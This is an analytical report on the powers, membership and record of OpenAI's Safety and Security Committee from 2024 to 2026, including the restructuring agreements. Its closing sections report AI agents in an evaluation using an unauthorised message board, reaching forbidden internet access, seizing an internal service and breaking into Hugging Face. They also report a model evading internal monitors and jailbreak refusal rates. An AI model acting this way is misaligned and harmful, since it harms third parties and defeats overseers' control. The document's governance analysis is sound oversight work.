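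Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote a more pointed letter on 8 August. They asked for a flowchart of OpenAI's safety review showing who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto. Kwon had told the senators that a Deployment Safety Board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", and Warren and Trahan asked what the threshold was and how that board made decisions. OpenAI now had a Deployment Safety Board, a Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee, and had not explained publicly how the three were related.

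Warren and Trahan also asked about Altman's investments. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, they put these at $2.8 billion or more, including stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. His 7.6% stake in Reddit gained $69 million in value when OpenAI announced a deal to train models on Reddit's content. He had also invested in Rain AI, a start-up from which OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips. Warren and Trahan argued that such interests might strengthen his incentive to release products quickly regardless of safety. They asked whether OpenAI had ever required him to sell holdings or recuse himself from decisions.

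The link between a stake in Reddit and a rushed launch is rather indirect. The question about recusal applied directly to the safety committee, because Altman sat on it while he was chief executive. Of all the requests from Congress, this one came closest to a call for him to leave the committee, which he did in September.

### The September 2024 change

The 90 days ran out on 26 August. Three weeks later, on 16 September, OpenAI published the results in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee had made recommendations in five areas, and OpenAI said it was adopting them:

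- Independent governance: the committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee" with Kolter as chair.
- Security: OpenAI would restrict access to information more tightly inside the company and hire more staff for round-the-clock security operations. It was also considering an industry centre where AI companies could share intelligence about threats.
- Transparency: it would look for more ways to explain its safety work, beyond the system cards that describe each model's capabilities and risks.
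- Outside organisations: it would seek more independent testing of its models. It had recently reached agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes.
- A single safety framework: it would set clear criteria for launching a model, in an integrated framework that the committee would approve.

The second, third and fourth areas mostly extended work already under way, and a promise to "look for more ways" commits OpenAI to very little. The other two affected who had authority over safety.

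| | May 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman; Nakasone and Kolter joined later | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman |
| Task | Review safety processes within 90 days and advise the board on critical decisions | Oversee the safety and security of model development and release |
| Powers | Recommendations only | With the full board, may delay a release; approves the planned safety framework |
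| Information | Not specified | Leadership's briefings on major releases; regular technical reports, including on monitoring after release |
| Staff | Five employees as members, plus outside advisers | No employees as members; regular contact with the safety and security teams |

OpenAI's promise to brief the committee on the evaluations for every major release was a substantial improvement, because the old board had learned about safety reviews from Altman and by accident. The promise also makes the April 2025 framework look somewhat less bad, because the committee may still receive regular reports that the framework no longer guarantees. But OpenAI did not say how long before a launch it would brief the committee, and the company's leaders would give the briefings.

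OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with the authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. The wording doesn't make clear whether the committee can delay a release alone or needs the full board's agreement. The difference matters because Altman sits on the full board.

The board defined the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent (a resolution that directors sign instead of voting at a meeting) dated 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement. OpenAI has not published the consent, which presumably settles whether the committee can act alone. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which gave the consent contractual backing, quotes only a line about overseeing and reviewing "safety and security processes and practices" for developing and releasing models. The memorandum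 also states that the committee "has and will continue to have" authority to halt releases. That wording suggests that the committee can act alone, but it dates from thirteen months after the consent. Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to release the consent in September 2026.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI carried out its plan for the committee to approve the new integrated safety framework. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework does not list the committee's approval among the steps for changing the document. The committee may have approved that version anyway, or the integrated framework may be a separate document.

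### Why did Altman leave?

OpenAI's September announcement listed the committee's four members, and Altman and Taylor were not among them. It did not mention Altman at all, and TechCrunch concluded that he had left the committee, as ETCentric noted. TIME reported that Taylor and the staff experts were leaving too.

OpenAI said it made the change because of the recommendation to establish independent governance. TIME presented Altman's exit as a consequence of that recommendation, since he ran the company's business operations. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, wrote that the move was "seemingly made to address concerns about potential conflicts of interest". Morris's inference is plausible, but OpenAI never gave this reason. Business Insider's *Sam Altman is leaving a key OpenAI board* (2024) suggested that the change would relieve critics who had doubted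 that a committee could be a watchdog with the chief executive on it.

There is some evidence that Altman accepted the change. He belonged to the committee that recommended independent governance, and he was a director when the board adopted its written consent, which the memorandum calls unanimous, so he must have signed it. His signature doesn't show whether leaving was his own idea or the other directors had to persuade him.

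A rule against managers would not explain why Taylor also left, because he was not an employee. A rule against business ties would have excluded him, since he runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, but it should also have excluded D'Angelo, who stayed. Perhaps the directors thought that Taylor, as chairman, should not sit on a committee that advises the board he leads. Or he may have been too busy.

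OpenAI was also trying to raise money at a $150 billion valuation, and Reuters had reported that the deal might depend on changing the company's corporate structure. A safety committee without the chief executive would have been easier to defend to regulators examining such a change. No public evidence shows that this influenced the directors.

Criticism from Congress and the press probably made the committee's independence seem more urgent. There is no sign that Altman left over a dispute about a particular model or because the committee found fault with his conduct.

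### How independent was the new committee?

When companies call directors independent, they usually mean only that the directors are not managers and have no other relationship with the company that might compromise their judgement. The September committee clearly met the first condition. Removing Altman and the staff members was an improvement because the remaining members could now discuss his decisions without him or anyone who worked for him present.

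Of the four members, D'Angelo had the clearest commercial conflict but had also shown most clearly that he would oppose Altman. Not For Private Gain describes Poe, his company's chatbot platform, as a major OpenAI customer. A delayed model could therefore affect his own product, although less than if Poe relied on OpenAI alone. He had been a director since 2018, as Analytics India Magazine noted, and had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

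Kolter was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. Companies like OpenAI are its natural customers, but OpenAI's announcement of his appointment mentions no contract with Gray Swan. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain listed directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and D'Angelo was the only one of these four on the list.

Some critics questioned whether the committee was independent. Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) pointed out that it consisted of existing OpenAI directors. ETCentric added that independent overseers generally have no financial ties to a company, while companies pay their directors. Taken literally, that standard would disqualify almost every independent director in America, but the underlying point is right because the committee was part of OpenAI and its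 members shared legal responsibility for the organisation they were checking. Toner and McCauley had made a broader version of this argument in *The Economist* in May, writing that "without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable".

The committee depended on management for information, which was probably a bigger weakness than its members' business interests. Altman had left, but his subordinates would still prepare the evaluations and brief the directors. The promised contact with safety staff would help if those staff felt able to speak freely. The committee had no employees as members and only one machine learning researcher, Kolter. OpenAI did not announce any staff to assist him, and he also ran a university department and was chief expert at the engineering company Bosch.

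### The review of o1

The committee's first reported act concerned o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason through problems before answering. OpenAI released a preview version in the week before the September announcement, then disclosed that the committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety evaluations. The full board had also reviewed the safety assessment.

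OpenAI cited this review as an example of the committee's work, but the new committee could not have carried it out before the launch, because the preview came out before the board signed the written consent of 15 September. The review probably took place before the launch, when the committee still included Altman and could only make recommendations. A later review would have been too late to delay the launch.

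The review shows that by September 2024 the directors were looking at test results for a specific model, which their predecessors apparently did not do for GPT-4 Turbo. Reviewing the launch criteria was arguably more valuable than reviewing the results, because a model can pass every test if the pass mark is too low. But OpenAI did not report what the committee concluded, whether it asked for any changes, or whether Altman took part.

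## What powers did the committee keep after the October 2025 restructuring?

The Safety and Security Committee kept its authority to hold back a model, although the nonprofit lost much of its control over the rest of the business. OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general in writing that the committee will keep this authority. It might still lose a serious dispute, because the nonprofit's full board can probably replace the committee's members, and nine of the board's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company the committee oversees.

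### The plans of December 2024 and May 2025

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have removed the nonprofit from the business almost entirely. A PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more say over the PBC than any other minority stockholder. A safety committee inside the nonprofit would therefore have had no AI development to oversee.

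Opponents argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it. On this view, making the company richer did not justify giving up control over how it develops AGI.

OpenAI changed course in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise" and become a significant shareholder in the PBC. It said the board decided this after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general.

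That month, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the revised plan still had a large gap. The old company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, but directors of a Delaware PBC have no such duty unless its certificate of incorporation (founding charter) imposes one. By default, they balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Even if the nonprofit had chosen every director, they would therefore have had to weigh profit when deciding whether a model was safe to release. The October agreements closed this gap only for safety and security.

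### Who owns the company and who controls it

When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit owned 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

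The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N stock, which only the nonprofit holds. The stock gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. Fortune (2026) wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control", but that figure describes ownership.

The power to remove directors is shared with stockholders. Under the PBC's certificate, they can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's summary of its terms mentions this. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that stockholders could use the vote against directors they considered too devoted to the mission.

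The danger seems modest for now. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of the remaining shares at closing, which is impossible without Microsoft. If the removal succeeded, the nonprofit could fill the vacancy with someone of similar views.

Class N stock can also protect directors from outsiders, but it helps the mission only if the people who control it care about the mission. Not For Private Gain cited a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk.

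OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated. Both agreed not to object to the restructuring, on largely matching conditions, but neither formally approved it.

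### The approval right and the power to halt releases

Once the business belonged to a separate public benefit corporation (PBC) with its own board, a committee of the nonprofit could no longer simply give it orders. Paragraph 9 of OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) therefore keeps the committee in the nonprofit and requires the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

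The word "effective" could mean that a release needs the committee's approval, or only that the committee can stop a release it objects to. The right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but the public has never seen a full account of that practice.

OpenAI had not published the contract by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of it and of any material amendments, so at least one regulator should know which reading is correct. The Delaware Department of Justice omitted the approval right from its public summary, although it called the committee a "critical decision maker". Not For Private Gain cites a matching paragraph in Delaware's full statement, so the two states probably agreed on the approval right.

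Paragraph 11 is clearer, confirming that the committee can halt a release that the risk thresholds would permit, so it can stop even a model that staff rate below High. Delaware's wording is nearly identical. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, neither text leaves this decision to the full board.

It is unclear whether the committee can also stop a model that OpenAI is still training or testing. The strongest measure paragraph 11 names is halting a release. However, the committee's general oversight under paragraph 9 covers "model development and deployment", so the contract may give it some authority before a release. The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that involved no release.

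Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the PBC. The chair may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and must receive everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. This is much better access to information than Toner and McCauley had. But if management doesn't tell the PBC's directors about a problem, paragraph 10 doesn't entitle the chair to hear about it either.

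The committee can ask for more under paragraph 13, which requires the PBC to give the nonprofit reasonable free access to its models, research and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could presumably use this access to borrow engineers for its own tests of a model, though they would still work for the company they were checking.

### The mission-only rule

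On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors "must solely consider the Mission", according to *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter that obtained and published the certificate. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Paragraph 8 of the memorandum required OpenAI to include this rule.

California applies the rule to the "PBC Board" and Delaware to the "PBC directors", which probably makes no practical difference. More importantly, neither state mentions the company's managers. Altman makes preparedness decisions as chief executive, but the rule as worded binds him only when he acts as a director. The PBC's board could instruct him to follow the same standard, but OpenAI has not announced any such instruction.

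The rule's scope is also vague. Both states apply it to all actions and decisions that the committee's members take in that role, so the committee can arguably bring a subject under the rule by taking it up. Beyond that, OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission.

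A director can follow the rule and still favour a risky release, because they may sincerely believe that humanity will benefit from having a model sooner, or that a delay would help a less careful competitor. Such arguments are hard to distinguish from commercial ones because both support the same launch date. The rule probably works best when the reasoning is crude, for example when the minutes record that the board approved a launch to meet a revenue target.

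Fortune reported that OpenAI had removed every reference to safety from the mission statement in its 2025 tax filing. This should not change what the directors must consider, because paragraph 3 ties the PBC's mission to the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's attorney general described that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

The PBC cannot drop the mission-only rule by itself. Under paragraph 7 it needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action:

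- changing its corporate governance guidelines
- amending the article of its certificate that contains the mission
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other stock that can vote on directors, with some exceptions for acquisitions
- changing its certificate or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the holder of Class N stock

The mission-only rule is in the same article as the mission, so the nonprofit would have to consent to removing the rule. Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice to California's attorney general before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, including a change to the mission or a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock. Deleting the mission-only rule would break paragraph 8, but it is not clearly one of the changes that require notice.

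None of the six is an ordinary business decision. If the PBC wanted to change its prices, sign a military contract or build a data centre, the nonprofit could object only by showing that safety or security was at stake, or by replacing directors.

### A release the committee opposes

Suppose that in December 2026 Altman wants to launch a model ahead of a competitor, and the committee thinks its safeguards are too weak. The committee appears to have five members: Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Inside Philanthropy listed D'Angelo and Nakasone as members in August 2026, and there is no public sign that Seligman has left. In the most extreme split, all five object and the nonprofit's other six directors (Altman, Bret Taylor, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez and Robin Vince) all want the launch.

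The PBC's board meets first. Kolter and Christiano attend as nonvoting observers. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who are also PBC directors, lose the vote six to three.

If the committee orders a halt, Altman can offer stronger safeguards or a smaller release and ask it to reconsider. But neither he nor the PBC's board can override the halt without breaking the company's commitments to the nonprofit and the attorneys general.

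The six could instead try the nonprofit's board, where they have a majority of six to five.

| What someone might try | Who would decide | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Launch despite the halt | Altman or the PBC's board | The PBC's contract with the nonprofit, and the restructuring agreements |
| Cancel this halt | Possibly a majority of the nonprofit's board | OpenAI's promise that the committee will "continue to have" the authority |
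| Replace the committee's members | Probably a majority of the nonprofit's board | The chair cannot be a PBC director |
| Reduce the committee's authority | Probably a majority of the nonprofit's board | Advance notice to California, and the same promise |
| Dissolve the committee | Probably a majority of the nonprofit's board | Paragraph 9, unless a successor committee takes over its powers |
| Remove PBC directors who favour the launch | A majority of the nonprofit's board | The committee has only five of the eleven votes |

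The entries marked "probably" rest on ordinary Delaware law, under which a board normally chooses its committees' members and can change or dissolve the committees. The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, and a later resolution could presumably replace it. OpenAI's current bylaws might make this harder. The memorandum does not explicitly bar the full board from overruling its committee.

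Replacing the members looks like the easiest route. OpenAI must notify California in advance of "material changes to the SSC's authority", but replacing members doesn't change that authority. Kolter's place isn't guaranteed either, because the memorandum names him as chair only at the time of the restructuring. The six would still need a chair who isn't on the PBC's board, so they could appoint a newcomer, or one of them could give up a PBC seat.

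Altman's vote would be decisive. If he abstained, the board would split five to five and the motion would presumably fail, but the memorandum does not require him to abstain.

All eleven directors owe their duty to the mission when they act for the nonprofit. Removing a safety committee to earn revenue from a model would breach that duty, and either attorney general could sue the directors. Knowing this, at least some of the six would probably hesitate. The committee therefore has a good chance of winning a dispute that lasts a few weeks, since the model stays unreleased while the other directors decide whether to take such a conspicuous step. It is weaker in a long dispute, because a majority could change the committee's membership gradually and give ordinary reasons for each change.

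Problems are more likely if the committee is divided. Three of its five members are PBC directors, and OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rule. If a majority decides, the other two members, Kolter and Christiano, cannot halt anything without the vote of at least one PBC director.

### The same directors on two boards

At the restructuring, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter joined the PBC's board. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). By early September, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board.

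OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way "to avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit. The directors in 2023 struggled mainly because they knew too little about the company, and a nonprofit board made up only of outsiders might have the same problem. Directors who sit on both boards routinely see the company's plans.

The drawback is that directors who sit on both boards have two sets of duties. On questions outside safety and security, they have to weigh stockholders' financial interests when voting as PBC directors, but put the mission first when voting as nonprofit directors. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could do this consistently. It argued that if the shared directors ended up loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove PBC directors would be "effectively meaningless", since they would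 be supervising themselves.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete, thought the directors' duty to the mission partly solved this problem, because the attorneys general can enforce it. Paragraph 21 adds annual training for directors who serve on both boards, covering their duties to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, which is an odd choice because the training is meant to teach directors to be independent of the PBC.

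Many of the directors also have business interests in OpenAI or its market. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten in September 2026. Besides Taylor (through Sierra) and D'Angelo (through Poe), it listed four others:

- Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy.
- Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
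- Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, a customer.
- Vince runs the bank BNY, also a customer.

These commercial ties vary widely. A large bank has little to gain from one model coming out a month earlier, while Sierra depends on OpenAI's models for its product. Of the six directors with such ties, only D'Angelo sits on the safety committee. In the example above, six directors want the launch, and all except Desmond-Hellmann have such ties. The committee is therefore more independent than the board, which can replace the committee's members.

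The memorandum does not exclude such directors. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides which directors' outside interests could compromise their judgement.

### Has OpenAI filled the second nonprofit-only seat?

The attorneys general reduced the overlap slightly by requiring a second director, besides the committee's chair, who serves only the nonprofit. OpenAI had until late October 2026, one year after the restructuring, to meet this requirement.

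Christiano, who joined on 9 September, is the only candidate so far, because he is just an observer on the PBC's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests, and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) likewise described himself as joining the nonprofit board.

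The wording of the requirement differs between the two states:

| Source | Who has to serve only on the nonprofit's board | Does Christiano fit? |
|---|---|---|
| California's memorandum | "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the chair | Depends on the meaning of "current" |
| Delaware's summary | At least two directors, including the chair | Yes |
| OpenAI's description | A second director who will "transition" from both boards to the nonprofit's alone | Not literally |

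Under Delaware's version, OpenAI met the deadline about seven weeks early. California's version is harder to interpret because "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025 or someone who is a director when the year is up. Christiano counts only under the second reading. Under the first, one of the directors on both boards had to give up a PBC seat. OpenAI's use of "transition" supports the first reading.

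The OpenAI Foundation's list of announcements, as of 23 November 2026, includes no change to the board after Christiano's appointment. The Foundation mentioned its commitments to the attorneys general when it appointed him, but did not say that he filled the required seat. There is no public sign that California has objected.

OpenAI has probably complied. The requirement exists to add a director to the nonprofit's board who has no duties to the PBC, and Christiano serves that purpose at least as well as a director who had just left the PBC's board. Even OpenAI's critics seem to have expected a newcomer, since Not For Private Gain discussed the requirement in November 2025 while urging OpenAI to appoint a new, independent director with relevant expertise. One advantage of the stricter reading is that a transfer would have reduced the number of directors who sit on both boards from nine to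 eight.

### Was the settlement a good one?

OpenAI's main argument was about money. In its May 2025 letter, which Obsolete reported on at the time, it told California that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. OpenAI argued that ordinary shares would make it easier to raise capital, and that a valuable stake would give the nonprofit money to spend on its mission. On closing day, OpenAI said it had made several changes after talks with the states and that the public was better off as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI announces public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC* (2025).

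Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, defended the new structure as one that "requires primacy for safety and security". Her office had hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and spent more than a year on the review. She presented the nonprofit's continued control, which OpenAI had originally proposed to end, as something she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had won.

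These powers are a strong defence against the December 2024 plan. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against that plan, called the result "a substantial improvement" and considered the approval right the most important change. Obsolete, another critic, described the governance terms as a relative win.

This defence is weaker when the new structure is compared with OpenAI's old one. The old nonprofit could direct the whole business, and its mission outranked profit in every decision. Not For Private Gain concluded that the restructuring "plainly does not advance its charitable mission", because OpenAI had given up safeguards without showing that this would help the mission. Obsolete made a similar legal objection and added that the nonprofit had lost its claim to all profits above the old caps, which could have been worth far more than its 26% stake if OpenAI became as successful as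 it hoped.

OpenAI could reply that the old safeguards existed mostly on paper, but the consumer group Public Citizen saw that as a reason to doubt the new ones. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, called the nonprofit's control under the new structure "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Altman's dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but its reversal on balance supports Weissman's point.

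Not For Private Gain also raised a concern about the warrant, which gives the nonprofit more shares only if the price rises more than tenfold. The nonprofit therefore has a reason to favour fast growth when caution might be wiser. This seems a minor concern for any single release, because the extra shares would go to the nonprofit, not the committee's members, and a delay of a few weeks is trivial over 15 years.

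The settlement looks better for safety decisions alone than its critics' overall verdict suggests. The committee's power to halt a release used to rest on an unpublished resolution of its own board, and now also rests on agreements with two states and a contract with the company. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up control over commercial decisions that can affect safety indirectly, such as how much computing power goes to safety research or how quickly the company promises investors a new model.

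### What a share listing could change

OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report that Not For Private Gain cited. A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors as long as it holds the Class N stock, however small its other stake becomes. Giving other shares votes on directors would require the nonprofit's written approval, and a material cut in the nonprofit's own rights would also require 21 days' notice to California.

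The obvious weakness is that the nonprofit's board could agree to a request from the company. Paragraph 2 allows the board to give up the Class N stock entirely, and nine of the eleven people who would vote on such a request are also directors of the company.

New shares would also dilute the nonprofit's ordinary stake, which is its main defence against the stockholders' power to remove directors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain calculated that the nonprofit's stake fell to about 22% if all of that money bought new shares. The other stockholders would then need about 86% of the remaining shares to remove a director the nonprofit supported, down from 90% at closing. That threshold is still high, but each further sale of new shares would lower it.

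A listing would also put more pressure on the committee. News of a halted model could reduce the share price within minutes, along with the value of the nonprofit's endowment. Under the mission-only rule, the PBC's directors may not consider stockholders' losses, but stockholders could still complain about them.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will both survive a listing. As of September 2026, the group knew of no amendment to the PBC's certificate since the restructuring. Outsiders can inspect the certificate, so they could spot a change to the Class N stock, but they would learn of a change to the committee's contract only if OpenAI or California's attorney general disclosed it.

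## How has the committee used its powers?

The Safety and Security Committee has formally asked OpenAI to delay a model at least twice, and its chair says nobody resisted. This is good evidence that the committee does more than review reports. But OpenAI has not credited it with any of the major release decisions of 2026, and there is no public sign that it knew about the early warnings before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

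### Two formal delays

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions its requests for more information before its final review had also delayed models, and that there had been no pushback. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for *The Verge*, also reported the two formal requests.

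Kolter had been more guarded six months earlier. He told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays "until certain mitigations are met", but declined to say whether it had ever done so because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

The trial revealed only the outline of what OpenAI had kept private. The public still doesn't know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted, what worried the committee, what OpenAI changed as a result, or whether the requests came before or after the October 2025 restructuring. The timing may not matter much, since Kolter told the Associated Press that the restructuring agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

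His testimony deserves fairly high weight because he was under oath and gave a number that the company's records could contradict, although he was describing his own work and an effective safety committee made OpenAI look better in court. Even *Not For Private Gain*, which is very critical of OpenAI's governance, accepts the testimony as evidence that the company is respecting the committee's power to require safeguards.

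The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. Holding back a finished model while a competitor launches would hurt OpenAI far more than waiting a week for another test, and nobody has said publicly that the committee has ever insisted on holding one back. Kolter also spoke of "requests" both times, although the restructuring agreements let the committee order a halt. As long as OpenAI grants every request, it will remain unclear what would happen if the company refused an order.

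The informal delays may reveal more about the committee's power than the formal ones. If a question from the committee can hold up a model "prior to final review", at least some releases seem to wait until that review is finished. This supports the stronger reading of the committee's "effective approval right", under which OpenAI needs the committee to consent rather than just not object. The evidence is only one phrase from a witness who was not being asked to interpret the contract, and it may apply only to major models. But if this is the usual practice, the committee has more influence than the Preparedness Framework suggests.

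### GPT-6 Astra

Kolter made both of his formal requests before OpenAI faced its two hardest known release decisions of 2026. One was whether to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release.

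The evidence for that judgement was mixed enough for an outside director to have had questions about it:

- In tests with requests designed to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%.
- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never did.
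- OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The first result means that the model failed to refuse roughly one disallowed request in twelve, though OpenAI had other safeguards to back up the refusals. The third is more troubling, because OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a backup in case the model misbehaved. Reasonable directors could have disagreed about whether all this "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm.

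OpenAI has not said who made the judgement. Its announcements use "we" throughout and do not mention the committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he designated. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, described the committee as having the final say over OpenAI's releases, including Astra. This describes its authority fairly, but isn't evidence that the committee voted on Astra or asked for any changes.

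The committee probably did review the model. OpenAI promised in September 2024 to brief it on every major release, and Kolter's testimony suggests that the company has kept that promise in some form. If so, the members presumably raised no lasting objection. It is still odd that OpenAI publicised the committee's review of o1 in 2024 but said nothing about the committee's part in releasing a much more dangerous model. OpenAI could have confirmed that the committee had seen the evidence and agreed without revealing anything secret.

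### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was delaying its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the company's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

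There is no public evidence that the committee ordered or requested this delay. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. The committee could have contributed by asking the kind of questions Kolter described, but on the available evidence, the credit belongs to the staff and whichever managers listened to them.

This is how the system should usually work. If researchers find a problem and Leadership holds the model back, the committee has no reason to use its powers. If the committee often had to halt releases, the earlier checks would probably be failing. But the case is little evidence of how the committee would act if Leadership wanted to launch a model that the company's researchers considered unsafe.

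### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California later sued OpenAI over the incident. The break-in is the best available test of whether the committee is told about dangers inside the company, because staff had noticed related problems weeks earlier. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

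| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI is known to have told the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking evaluation; on-call responders advised that it need not stop | Nothing |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and took it offline | Nothing |
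| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert, connected it to the attack and informed Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | Regular briefings on new security controls and their effects |

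"Nothing" here means no public record, but the committee may have received private reports. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier failures. It is unlikely that anyone had explained them properly, because OpenAI says even the leaders responsible for responding to the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered.

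The committee would have had time to act on a warning. The attack on Hugging Face came more than six weeks after the first observations in late May and two weeks after the alert of 27 June. Even directors who meet only occasionally could have asked for an explanation or insisted on better monitoring before the evaluations continued.

The resumption on 7 July was probably the committee's best opportunity to intervene. OpenAI had just learned that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and it restarted the evaluations two days later, after fixing some of the weaknesses. The agents were back on the internet within a day. If a restart after a serious breach had required approval from someone outside the research organisation, staff would at least have had to explain what had happened and why they thought it would not happen again. The committee might have approved the restart anyway,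 since the security team believed it had fixed the problem.

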